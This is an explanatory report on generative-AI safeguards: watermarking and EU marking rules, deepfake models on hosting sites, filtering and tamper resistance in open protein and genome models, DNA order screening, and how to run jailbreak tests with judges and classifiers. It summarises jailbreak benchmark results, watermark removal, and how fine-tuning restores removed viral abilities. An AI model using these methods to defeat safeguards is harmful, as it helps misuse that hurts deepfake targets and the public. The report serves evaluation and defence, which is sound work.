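Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt from the marking requirement. Medianews' *Od 2 grudnia starsze generatory AI też muszą znakować treści* (2026) reports that the European Commission's non-binding guidelines give spell-checking, format conversion and minor cropping as examples. The guidelines also exempt source code and very short outputs, such as single words or photo captions. Providers do not have to mark anything generated before 2 August 2026.

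A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, sets out more specific measures. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains its main requirements for providers:

- Images, audio and video generally need at least two layers of marking, because no single technique currently meets all the legal criteria.
- Free-form text needs only a watermark, because it can't carry metadata, and texts under 200 tokens need none.
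- Providers must offer a tool that detects their marks, in principle free of charge.
- By 2 February 2027, providers must make their watermark detectors interoperable, for example by running a shared detector or giving others a standard way to query theirs.

The code also requires providers to sign and time-stamp the metadata. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says that only C2PA meets that description. The 200-token limit is sensible because a green-list watermark with 65% green tokens needs nearly that many to give strong evidence. Without the interoperability rule, fact-checkers would have to try each company's detector in turn.

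By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had signed the provider part of the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. The European Commission's page about it says signatories can rely on the code's measures to show that they comply. Other companies have to convince the authorities that their own measures are adequate.

Some transparency duties in the AI Act require more than an invisible mark. Companies that publish deepfakes must label them visibly, even if the generator has already marked the file. According to the European Commission's guidelines (2026), marks that chatbot users can't perceive are not enough to tell them they are talking to a machine. People who use AI privately don't have to add visible labels, so the invisible mark may be the only sign that a picture in a private group chat is artificial.

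### What marks cannot show

Marking does not protect a person whose intimate image someone has generated. An image with a perfect watermark and signed metadata still humiliates her, and colleagues who see it may not care that it is fake. The mark might help investigators find the service that produced the image, but only after the harm has occurred. This is why the EU bans such images separately.

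A missing mark doesn't prove that a picture is genuine. If 300 of 1,000 pictures come from generators and a detector finds marks on 200 of those, then 100 of the 800 pictures with no detected mark, or one in eight, are artificial. The risk is probably higher for a picture that someone has a motive to fake, because that person can choose a generator that adds no mark or run an open model and leave out the marking step.

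*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a missing manifest would be suspicious only if genuine material carried one too. That would require support from cameras, editing programs and platforms, and most old photographs would still lack one.

The presence of a mark can also mislead. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) distinguishes provenance, the history of a file, from authenticity, which includes whether the content truthfully represents real events. A photographer might use an AI tool to remove a lamp post from a real picture of a protest, and the mark could lead viewers to think the protest never happened. Conversely, a camera can sign a genuine photograph of a staged scene. Gowal and colleagues also list forgery as a threat to watermarks, since someone could try to discredit a real picture by making it appear artificial.

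### Why no watermark is permanent

There is a general argument that any invisible watermark can be removed. A detector is useful only if it flags very few unmarked pictures. For any marked picture, there must therefore be others that show the same scene equally well and that the detector would not flag. Someone with unlimited time and computing power who can alter a picture without spoiling it could in principle reach one of them. A better design can slow this down but can't rule it out. The same applies to text, because there is almost always another way to say the same thing.

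*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* states that no watermark is secure against a determined attacker with full knowledge of how it works. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible, so they try to make the most important attacks difficult and expensive.

Making a mark harder to remove still helps, because most people who share a generated picture never try. Someone who invents a hoax may make the effort, but a person who posts an AI-generated picture of a storm for fun probably won't, and a platform can still label that picture if strangers later take it for news. Providers can make removal harder still by limiting how often anyone may query the detector, since an attacker can learn something about how it works from each answer. This conflicts to some extent with the European code's aim of making detection tools widely available. The code guarantees unlimited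 free access to particular groups, including regulators, journalists and independent researchers, so providers seem to have some room to restrict heavy use by others.

Even when some people remove watermarks, the remaining ones can also help to measure how much generated material is in circulation. For example, if a platform finds watermarks on 6% of its pictures, and tests show that 75% of watermarks survive, then about 8% of the pictures came from generators that add watermarks. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* describes this use as more promising than proving the origin of individual files.

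## Openly released models, including protein and genome generators

Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave out the watermark and remove most of the other safeguards just as easily. The table lists the safeguards of a hosted service and shows what happens to each when the developer publishes the weights.

| Safeguard | After publication |
|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Remains until someone trains the model on the missing material |
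| Safety training and concept erasure | Remain until someone retrains the weights or finds an input that gets around the change |
| Steering during sampling | Users can leave it out |
| Checks on prompts and outputs | Users can delete them, because they are separate programs |
| Account monitoring | Disappears, because there are no accounts |
| Marking of outputs | Users can skip it, unless the weights themselves produce the mark |

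Stable Signature is an example of the exception in the last row, because its image decoder adds the watermark. However, a user can replace that decoder with one that doesn't.

Developers also can't fix the copies of an open model that people already have, even if they publish a safer version. With a hosted model, they can update the filter the day after someone discovers a new jailbreak.

After a model is openly released, two controls outside the model remain. Websites that distribute models can refuse to host some of them, which matters most for image models. Sometimes another company also controls what people can do with the output, which matters most in biology.

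### Image models of real people

Open image models have become a common starting point for deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures of identifiable people. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied this in *Deepfakes on Demand* by counting modified models on two large hosting sites, Civitai and Hugging Face. For ethical reasons, they generated no pictures and worked from the models' names, tags and descriptions instead.

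Researchers collected every model on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity", which uploaders use almost exclusively for models that produce photorealistic pictures of a particular person. By December 2024 there were 34,439 of these, with 14.9 million downloads. About 80% were LoRAs. Of the 2,804 people who uploaded them, about half uploaded only one model, and one person uploaded 975.

The second count covered variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on both sites. The researchers left out rarely used variants and, on Civitai, any that weren't LoRAs. They then read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349 variants and labelled each one by hand.

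| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Variants examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Variants made to depict a real person | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| Share of those that depict women | 95% | 97% |
| Downloads of those variants from Civitai | 759,049 | 721,705 |

Flux's deepfake variants had almost as many downloads as Stable Diffusion's, even though Flux had been available for only about five months. In December 2024, 44% of the sampled Flux LoRAs uploaded to Civitai depicted a real person.

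Not all the targets were famous. More than 1,000 of the "Celebrity" models had a tag referring to Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Many uploaders reported using as few as 20 pictures of the person, and according to one tutorial, training took 15 minutes on consumer hardware.

It is less certain how many of these models people used to make sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". Those tags probably understate such use, because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to be discreet. Download figures don't measure use either, since one person can download a model and never use it while another makes thousands of pictures with it. None of these figures include models that people share privately.

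A LoRA, like an uploaded photograph, supplies a woman's face from outside the original model, so neither data filtering nor concept erasure can protect her. A developer could try to release a model that can't depict naked bodies, but other people can add that ability with a second LoRA.

### What hosting sites can do

People who share a deepfake model usually put the name of the person it depicts in the title so that others can find it. This gives the hosting site information that an image filter lacks, because a photograph doesn't reveal the name of the person in it. The site can therefore remove such models without analysing any pictures, if its rules forbid them and its staff look for them.

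In 2024, model-hosting platforms had gaps in both their rules and their enforcement. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents, but Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 deepfake model variants there, and none of the descriptions they examined mentioned consent. Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people but did not clearly ban models that could make them, so someone uploading such a model could stay within the rules by choosing harmless sample pictures.

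Civitai enforced its ban on photorealistic depictions of minors much better. The researchers found no models made for that purpose, and the site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. This suggests that a host can keep out most models of a given kind if it tries, although both the host and the researchers may miss a model whose uploader conceals its purpose.

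In May 2025, Civitai banned models made to reproduce the likeness of real people. The ban closed the gap in its rules, but Civitai could not recall the copies people had already downloaded, and uploaders can move to another site. Hosting rules make deepfake models harder to find, which should reduce casual misuse more than misuse by someone who is prepared to train a LoRA.

### Weights that resist tampering

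Some researchers have tried to make a model's built-in safeguards tamper-resistant, meaning that removing them takes a lot of computation, data or skill.

The best-known method for LLMs is TAR, short for "tampering attack resistance", from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). During training, a program repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model to restore a dangerous ability. It then adjusts the original weights so that the simulated attack works less well. In simplified form, training minimises

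L_useful(θ) + λ · E_a[L_harm(a(θ))]

Here θ stands for the weights, a(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack a, and E_a for the average over attacks. L_useful is low if the model still does ordinary tasks well, L_harm is low if it remains safe after the attack, and λ balances the two. The method must also allow legitimate changes, since people download open models partly to adapt them. In one test, models trained with TAR could still learn from economics texts.

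Researchers usually measure tamper resistance by the number of fine-tuning steps needed to restore the dangerous behaviour. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* reports that refusal training fails within a few steps, while TAR lasted for hundreds on a model with 8 billion parameters. The models trained on filtered data in *Deep Ignorance* resisted for up to 10,000 steps. TAR's weakness is that it trains only against the attacks its developers simulate. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that neither TAR nor SEAM, which is designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model, was robust.

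Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a 10,000-step training run on the *Deep Ignorance* model would cost about $50 in computing time. This assumes that the attacker already has suitable training text. O'Brien and colleagues considered obtaining that text the greater obstacle.

IMMA, a method from 2023, applies a similar idea to diffusion models. It simulates attempts to teach an image model an unwanted concept and changes the weights so that these attempts work badly. But further training largely undid the effects of two simpler safeguards, concept erasure and the removal of children's pictures from the training data.

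Tamper resistance is also harder to apply to pictures of people. An LLM can lose the ability to learn about biological weapons and still learn economics, because the subjects differ. But an actor who trains a LoRA on 20 pictures of herself is teaching the model the same kind of thing as a stalker who trains one on 20 pictures of his neighbour. Weights that resisted the stalker's training would also resist the actor's, because the pictures don't show who consented.

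### Protein and genome generators

Biological generators produce sequences, which biologists write as strings of letters. In a protein sequence, each letter stands for an amino acid, while DNA is written with only four letters. Researchers use these models to design medicines and predict the effects of mutations.

Protein and genome generators often take a sequence as input instead of a written request, so the input may not reveal what the user wants. A vaccine researcher and an attacker could enter the same fragment of a virus. The output is also a sequence, so the model can't refuse in words. A company that hosts such a model can check who its users are and compare their sequences with lists of dangerous ones. Once the weights are public, people can run the model themselves without either check.

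When people use a biological model through an LLM agent, a system that can plan a task and operate other software, they again make a written request, which the agent can refuse. The agent's provider can also monitor the account. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), some companies' policies slow public access to agents that use biological tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that the combination may create risks that neither technology presents to the same degree alone. However, an agent's refusals protect against misuse of an open biological model only if the user needs that agent.

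Developers of open biological models have relied mainly on filtering the training data. Before training ESM3-open, a protein model, its developers removed sequences unique to viruses and sequences from an official list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also removed the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins.

### What Evo 2 left out

Evo 2, one of the largest open models in biology, predicts DNA sequences one letter at a time. The peer-reviewed paper *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that the model's training data contained 9 trillion DNA base pairs.

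The developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, so the exclusion covers many more viruses than those that infect people. They kept the genomes of bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and are useful in research.

Evo 2's developers then tested whether the exclusion had worked. The model predicted the sequences of the excluded viruses poorly, and its scores did not correlate with the measured effects of mutations in proteins from human viruses. When the team tried to make it produce such proteins, the results were essentially random. These tests show that the model as released had little ability in this area, but the developers warned that further training might get around the exclusion.

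### How much fine-tuning restores

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version of Evo 2 on genomes from 110 harmful viruses that infect people and set aside 12 others for testing. As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy on bacteriophages. They withheld some details of the method and did not publish their code.

Their main measure was perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next letter:

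perplexity = exp[−(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)]

Here n is the length of the sequence and p is the probability the model gave to each correct letter. A model that gave every correct letter a probability of 1 would score 1, and one that gave each of the four DNA letters a probability of 1/4 would score 4. The table shows the median results.

| Version of Evo 2 | Viruses in the fine-tuning data | Viruses set aside |
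|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Fine-tuned on bacteriophages | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Fine-tuned on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

The original model was barely better than guessing. Fine-tuning helped a great deal on the viruses used for fine-tuning, but much of that gain may be memorisation. On the viruses left out of fine-tuning, the improvement was small, and the difference from the control was not statistically significant.

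In a second test, the model had to identify mutations with a misuse-relevant effect in a virus absent from all its training data. It scored 0.59 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The original model and the control did no better than guessing, so some ability had returned, but an existing specialised tool scored 0.8. The study tested only prediction, not design. The researchers had also shortened the stretch of DNA the model could process at once, which may have weakened it.

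Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that after fine-tuning on some viral species, Evo 2 quickly learned to predict the sequences of a close relative it had not seen. The improvement was much smaller across wider groups of viruses, and in one case it was not significant. A filter that removes only a few named pathogens is therefore likely to fail if their relatives remain easy to obtain.

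Wei and colleagues also compared Evo 2's predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Fine-tuning raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, which is still weak but much closer to the results of models trained without a filter. Even without fine-tuning, a simple additional model could extract some information about the effects of mutations from Evo 2's internal activations.

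Neither study could compare Evo 2 with an identical model trained on unfiltered data, because no such model exists. Maiwald and colleagues, whose team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, made this kind of comparison with smaller protein models. They used the ESM-2 design to train models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

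The filter was selective and had more effect on larger models. The next table shows how much the rank correlation for mutations improved from the smallest model to the largest.

| Type of protein | Improvement without a filter | Improvement with viral proteins removed |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 |

The filtered models gained only 36% as much on viral proteins but almost exactly as much on the others. The viral figure is an average, and results varied widely by virus family. In the largest model, one family accounted for most of the loss, and proteins from some other families showed almost none. A developer who reports only an average could overlook a virus family for which the filter doesn't work.

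Further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. The cost rose with model size, but was at most about $80 of computing time even for the largest model. Performance on other proteins fell slightly.

This recovery was more complete than the one Black and colleagues achieved, probably in part because the models were given many sequences from the removed families, while Evo 2 was given 110 genomes and tested on unfamiliar viruses. The models and tests also differed. Together, the studies suggest that filtering makes a biological model less capable at release but gives limited protection against someone with the relevant data and skills.

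Much of that data is public, which makes viral sequences more like ordinary pictures of children than like the expert text in *Deep Ignorance*. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters misuse of open biological models but does not block it. GovAI also expects LLMs to help people remove such safeguards, so people may need less programming skill to do it.

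The studies measured how well models predict sequences and mutations. After spending the $80, someone who wanted to make a dangerous virus would still have to choose a design, obtain the material and make it work in a laboratory.

### Screening DNA orders

A protein design is only text until someone makes the protein, and that physical step allows a safeguard with no equivalent for images. A sexual deepfake, for example, harms the person in it as soon as someone shares it. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls DNA synthesis a key choke point because it turns digital designs into physical instructions. Many laboratories order their DNA from specialised companies, which can inspect orders before filling them.

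Screening software compares the order with a database of dangerous sequences. If the match is close enough, the company can examine the order and the customer before deciding whether to proceed. The screening applies regardless of which model produced the design or whether that model had safeguards.

Biosecurity screening resembles hash matching for abuse images and has a similar weakness. Natalio Krasnogor, a professor at Newcastle University, explains in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* that current screening relies mostly on similarity to known sequences. AI design tools might produce a protein that does the same thing as a known toxin but has a very different sequence.

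Microsoft and its partners tested whether the screening tools that DNA companies use could detect proteins of concern after they were redesigned with open-source software (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*). They generated more than 75,000 variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The tools did not detect the variants reliably, and one missed more than 75% of the potential toxins.

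The team kept the finding confidential while it worked with the software's suppliers. This process took ten months and ended with the team distributing a patch to DNA companies around the world before it published the study. Eric Horvitz, who led the project, describes the process in Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*.

After the patch, the tools missed 3% of the sequences that appeared most dangerous, according to GlobalSpec. The 75% and the 3% aren't directly comparable, because the 75% describes a single tool and the 3% covers only those sequences. The improvement was still large, and Wittmann and colleagues say it was greatest for the variants that mattered most, those more likely to keep their original function.

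The work was entirely computational, so nobody knows how many of the redesigned proteins would function, and some that passed screening may be harmless. The test also covered only the design tools available at the time. Later tools may require another patch, which a screening company can install but the developer of an open model cannot.

The greater weakness may be orders that nobody screens properly, since better screening software only helps at companies that use it. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) notes that most screening is still voluntary, that standards vary between companies, and that no universal rule requires the same checks for all orders.

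Some laboratories can also make DNA with their own equipment. James Diggans, who co-wrote the study, told AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that equipment makers could add another layer of control by screening their customers as well. He cited a 2023 US executive order that encouraged such screening, but the government has since rescinded it.

### How many biological models have safeguards

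Few biological models come with any safeguards. The International AI Safety Report 2026 puts the share at 3% of 375 surveyed tools, or about 11. A database from the research organisation Epoch AI covered more than 360 models when Villalobos and Atanasov described it in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, and it now lists more than a thousand.

The remaining 97% of models are not necessarily dangerous. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* divides the models by purpose. Many design proteins or drugs, while a smaller group predicts properties of pathogens, such as how easily they spread or whether they resist drugs. Models in the smaller group deserve more attention than, for example, one that predicts which molecules bind to a human protein.

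*We need more empirical research on biological AI model* also criticises such catalogues because they can record a model's size, whether its weights are public and which safeguards its developer reports, but can't show what the model enables someone to do. Size may be an especially poor guide to that, since the specialised tool in Black and colleagues' test did much better at one task than Evo 2, a far more general model.

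### Managed access and open release

Developers can't reliably protect a biological model after publishing it, so some people want them to control who receives the most capable ones. Under managed access, a developer keeps the weights and checks who its users are, or delays publication. *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues for governing the embargo period before a model with dangerous uses becomes widely available. Evaluators could use that period to test what the model can do, including what it might learn from additional data.

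Managed access can give legitimate researchers the dangerous abilities that a model's public version lacks. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training technique that concentrates knowledge of a sensitive subject in a small part of the network. The developer can remove that part for the public version and keep it in a second version for trusted users. Filtering the training data produces only the weaker model, unless the developer pays to train another.

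Supporters of openness argue that other scientists can check, reproduce and improve a model they can download, without needing anyone's permission to use it. The Evo 2 team published the model's weights, code and training data for these reasons. In Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, Anthony Costa of NVIDIA describes the release as a benefit to scientists around the world. Black and colleagues support stronger safeguards but acknowledge that limiting a model's knowledge of viruses may slow work on vaccines, including during a pandemic.

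The two sides disagree partly about how much a general biological model adds to the specialised tools and public data that people already have. So far, measurements show that it adds little in some respects. The fine-tuned Evo 2 was a mediocre predictor, which supports releasing that model openly. This result is weaker support for releasing the next model, because unfiltered models performed better on viral proteins as they got larger, and fine-tuning restored the abilities that filtering had removed.

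A developer also can't withdraw a model after releasing it openly, but can still open a restricted one later. Black and colleagues propose tests that aim to rule out particular harms with sufficient confidence, instead of only looking for signs of them. For an open model, such a test has to include versions that experts have fine-tuned on the data filtered out of its training. If those versions are dangerous, the fact that filtering makes the original look safe is not a good reason to publish it.

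## Running jailbreak and adversarial tests

A safeguard that works on ordinary requests may still fail against someone trying to defeat it. A jailbreak is an input written to make a system produce what its safeguards should prevent. Testers send many such inputs to a system and measure the share that succeed, called the attack success rate.

LLM researchers developed this kind of test, but testers can also use it on image generators. The result depends heavily on how many images the tester generates from each prompt, who judges them, what counts as a success, and how many prompts the tester uses.

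### The steps of a test

| Step | On an LLM | On an image generator |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the policy categories | Mostly topics, such as weapons or hate | Topics, plus harm to the people shown |
| Collect prompts | Forbidden and permitted questions | Forbidden and permitted scenes, including edits of uploaded photographs |
| Fix the attacker's access and number of tries | Single messages, conversations or the weights | The same, plus uploads, repeated edits and new seeds |
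| Generate | A few answers per prompt | Many pictures per prompt |
| Judge | A person or model reads the answer | A person or model views the picture, together with the prompt and any upload |
| Report | Attack success and over-refusal | The same, counted both per picture and per prompt |

Testers should check prompts before using them. For *JailbreakDiffBench*, a benchmark for image generators, Jin, Weng and colleagues had people relabel I2P, the prompt set behind several of the concept-erasure results above. The annotators found that 36.3% of its prompts were safe or unrelated to image safety, and another 35.1% concerned copyright, which the original labels did not include. Prompts with no harmful request usually make the attack success rate look too low. However, a prompt that sounds safe can still produce an unsafe picture, so testers should group such prompts separately instead of deleting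 them.

An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the results, while one with white-box access has the weights. A test of a hosted service can focus on black-box attacks, but a test of an open model has to include white-box attacks and attacks that train the model further. The test also needs a limit on the number of tries, because a real service may suspend an account after a few violations. A test with suspensions switched off measures only the filters.

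Test results should include over-refusal, because a system that blocked every request would have an attack success rate of zero. When Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to check prompts, it flagged 91% of the harmful ones, including attack prompts, but also 55% of the harmless ones. The smaller GPT-4o-mini flagged 84% of the harmful prompts and 14% of the harmless ones. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these two rates. Llama Guard 3 flagged no prompts and still had an accuracy of 68%, because most of the prompts were harmless.

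### Results from JailbreakDiffBench

Jin and colleagues then tested complete systems, in which GPT-4o-mini checked the prompts, a diffusion model generated the images, and a classifier called Multihead Detector checked the images. They applied five published attack methods to 400 harmful prompts and ran the resulting prompts on seven diffusion models. GPT-4o judged whether each attack had succeeded, and people then verified the harmful images. The table gives the range across the seven models.

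| Attack | Access | Got past both checks | Harmful picture, confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | Black-box | 54.0–58.5% | 4.25–8.0% |
| PGJ | Black-box | 49.75–52.25% | 1.25–5.5% |
| SneakyPrompt | Black-box | 6.75–8.25% | 6.25–8.25% |
| MMA | White-box | 4.25–5.25% | 4.0–5.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell | White-box | 0.5–0.75% | 0–0.5% |

The jailbreak methods DACA and PGJ got past the checks in about half of all attempts, but most of the resulting pictures were harmless. A prompt innocent enough to pass may no longer describe the harmful scene. A tester who counted only whether prompts got past the checks would report a success rate of up to 58.5%, but the highest rate that human reviewers confirmed was 8.25%.

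Even the 8.25% success rate may overstate how often the attacks worked. The benchmark formally defines a jailbreak as producing a picture that matches the original forbidden request, but the published success rates leave this condition out. For SneakyPrompt, only 30% to 47% of the pictures matched. The low success rates also came with a drawback for ordinary users, since the prompt check chosen for these systems had flagged 14% of harmless prompts.

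The comparison doesn't include the unmodified prompts as a baseline, as every test should. In the separate test of prompt checks, GPT-4o-mini missed about 21% of ordinary harmful prompts but only 1.5% of those in one attack set, probably because their strange wording made them easier to detect. An elaborate attack can therefore do worse than a plain request. Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* that plain rewording, which any user could do, succeeded in 49% to 74% of attempts on Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen.

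### Repeating each prompt

A prompt that fails with only a few seeds can look safe in a short test. If it fails with 5% of seeds, a test of 20 pictures, each made with a different seed, has a 64% chance of producing at least one violation. The next table gives the chance for other failure rates and numbers of pictures.

| Failure rate per seed | 1 picture | 4 pictures | 20 pictures | 100 pictures |
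|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 59% | 99% | nearly 100% |

*The Instability of Safety* recommends at least three samples per prompt for LLMs, but if a model fails on a prompt 5% of the time, three samples have only a 14% chance of including a failure.

Testers can count unsafe pictures or the prompts that produce at least one, and two models can match on the first count but differ widely on the second. Suppose two models each draw 20 pictures from each of 100 prompts, and 5% of each model's pictures are unsafe. In the first model, every prompt fails with 5% of seeds, so about 64 prompts produce at least one unsafe picture, and almost any user who keeps trying will eventually get one. In the second, five prompts always fail and the other 95 never do, so its operator, unlike the first model's, has a short list of prompts to study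 and can perhaps fix the problem.

Real models fall between these extremes. If every prompt in *No Safe Dose* had failed at the average rate of 15.58%, 93% of them would have produced an unsafe picture within 16 tries, but only about 42% did. Attack prompts show the same pattern. Mustafa and colleagues report that SneakyPrompt succeeded against an older version of Stable Diffusion on 20% of prompts with one picture each and on 38% with four. If the attack had been equally likely to work on every prompt, four pictures each would have given about 60%. A tester therefore can't calculate the effect of repeated tries from the average failure rate and has to generate the pictures.

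### Choosing a judge

A tester who runs 400 prompts with 20 seeds each has 8,000 images to judge. Few teams can pay people to view them all, so most tests use another model to judge them.

Early LLM tests only checked whether an answer began with a typical refusal phrase. This check took little compute, but an answer can avoid refusing and still contain nothing useful. The check also doesn't work on diffusion models, which never refuse in words. Newer judges for text assess the content, but they define success in different ways. For example, StrongReject scores how specific and convincing an answer is, while JailbreakRadar also counts incomplete or fictionalised help as a success.

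*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges of LLM answers with human labels. Five ran on the same LLM, so the differences between those five came mainly from their instructions and procedures. JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, agreed with people most often. JailbreakBench, which asks for one overall verdict, did much worse.

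The next table shows results for three of the judges on 330 difficult answers, none of which was an outright refusal. The counts are calculated from the scores Mu published.

| Judge | Counted as successes | Wrongly counted | Successes missed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | – | – | 22.1% |
| JADES | 77 | 10 | 6 | 23.3% |
| StrongReject | 80 | 15 | 8 | 24.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 85 | 30 | 18 | 25.8% |

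The rates look similar because the two kinds of error partly cancel out. But JailbreakBench misjudged 48 answers, three times as many as JADES. The errors also stop cancelling when successful attacks are rare. If π is the true success rate, r the judge's recall and f the share of failed attacks it wrongly counts as successes, the test will report

q = r·π + f·(1 − π)

JADES had a recall of 92% and a false positive rate of 3.9% on these answers, compared with 75% and 11.7% for JailbreakBench. Both would make a well-protected system look much worse than it is. If the true success rate were 1%, JADES would report about 4.8% and JailbreakBench about 12%.

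A tester can reverse the calculation:

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

This requires reliable values of r and f, which can change with the model and the attack. People therefore need to label a random sample of outputs from the test itself, including some that the judge classified as safe.

Mu's comparison is a single-author preprint, and both sets of answers are in English. The makers of JADES created one of the sets, which could have favoured JADES on that set, but it also did best on the other, which the makers of a competing judge created.

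Image classifiers disagree even more. Jin and colleagues ran seven of them on 5,439 unsafe and 6,000 harmless generated pictures. They tested the classifiers as filters, but researchers also use some of them as judges. The last column shows the attack success rate each would produce if 10% of the test pictures were unsafe.

| Classifier | Unsafe pictures caught | Harmless pictures flagged | Reported rate if the true rate is 10% |
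|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% | 11.3% |
| Multihead Detector, fine-tuned | 54.7% | 5.8% | 10.6% |
| Multihead Detector | 53.5% | 4.2% | 9.1% |
| Llava Guard | 44.9% | 4.1% | 8.1% |
| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% | 9.8% |
| Azure Image Moderation | 21.4% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | 4.0% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The same pictures could give a success rate of 0.7% or 11.3%, depending on the classifier. Q16 comes closest to the true rate, but only by luck. In every 1,000 pictures, it would correctly flag 41 and wrongly flag 57, so most of the pictures it flagged would be harmless. Azure and OpenAI's classifiers seldom flag harmless pictures, which may suit a busy service, but using them to measure attack success would make almost any generator look safe. Some of the differences between classifiers probably reflect different policies, since a classifier built to find nudity will not recognise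 harassment.

GPT-4o also did well as the judge in the attack tests, where the attack success rates it reported were never more than half a percentage point above those confirmed by people. However, people did not find more successes than GPT-4o in any of the 35 combinations of model and attack. This suggests that they reviewed only the pictures GPT-4o had flagged, which would reveal its false alarms but not its misses.

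The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded should not be the model that filters the output. Any picture that reaches the user has already passed that filter, so the same model would usually pass it again, and the measured attack success rate would be close to zero.

Testers can give a judge information that is unavailable to a filter. For example, a tester who uploads a portrait knows who is in it and what that person agreed to. Sharing this with the judge makes it possible to test for harm that depends on consent.

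### Unsafe pictures made and unsafe pictures shown

OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 with prompts designed to produce violations and sorted the results into three outcomes: a safe picture, no picture because a safeguard had blocked the request or the output, or an unsafe picture. The table gives the results for Sunburst, one of the two versions, and compares its failures with those of Images 2.0.

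| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Unsafe picture shown by Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
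| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 2.08% |

The attack success rate is 1.09% if success means that the user sees an unsafe image. If success means that the generator produces one, the rate could be between 1.09% and 23.0%, because the blocked share may include prompts that a safeguard stopped before generation. OpenAI's April test of Images 2.0 measured these outcomes separately. In instant mode, the rate was 0.9% for unsafe images shown to the user and 22.0% for unsafe images generated.

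The operator of a finished product mainly needs to know how many unsafe pictures reach users. A company that plans to put its own filters around a generator, or to run an open model, needs to know how many such pictures the generator makes. A published success rate is of little use to either without a definition of success.

The average also hides large differences between categories. Only 10.4% of the sexual prompts led to a safe picture, so OpenAI relies almost entirely on blocking for this category, and it works well. Of the sexual prompts that did not lead to a safe picture, about 0.6% led to an unsafe picture that the user would have seen, compared with 22% for wrongdoing. Wrongdoing may be harder to recognise in a picture than nudity.

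The card gives no results for permitted requests, so a reader can't tell how many legitimate pictures the system blocks to achieve these rates.

### How many prompts a test needs

The difference in unsafe pictures shown by Images 2.5 and 2.0 was not statistically significant, either overall or in any single category. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which compares two systems on the same prompts and uses only the prompts on which their outcomes differ. If the systems were equally safe, each of those prompts would be equally likely to favour either one.

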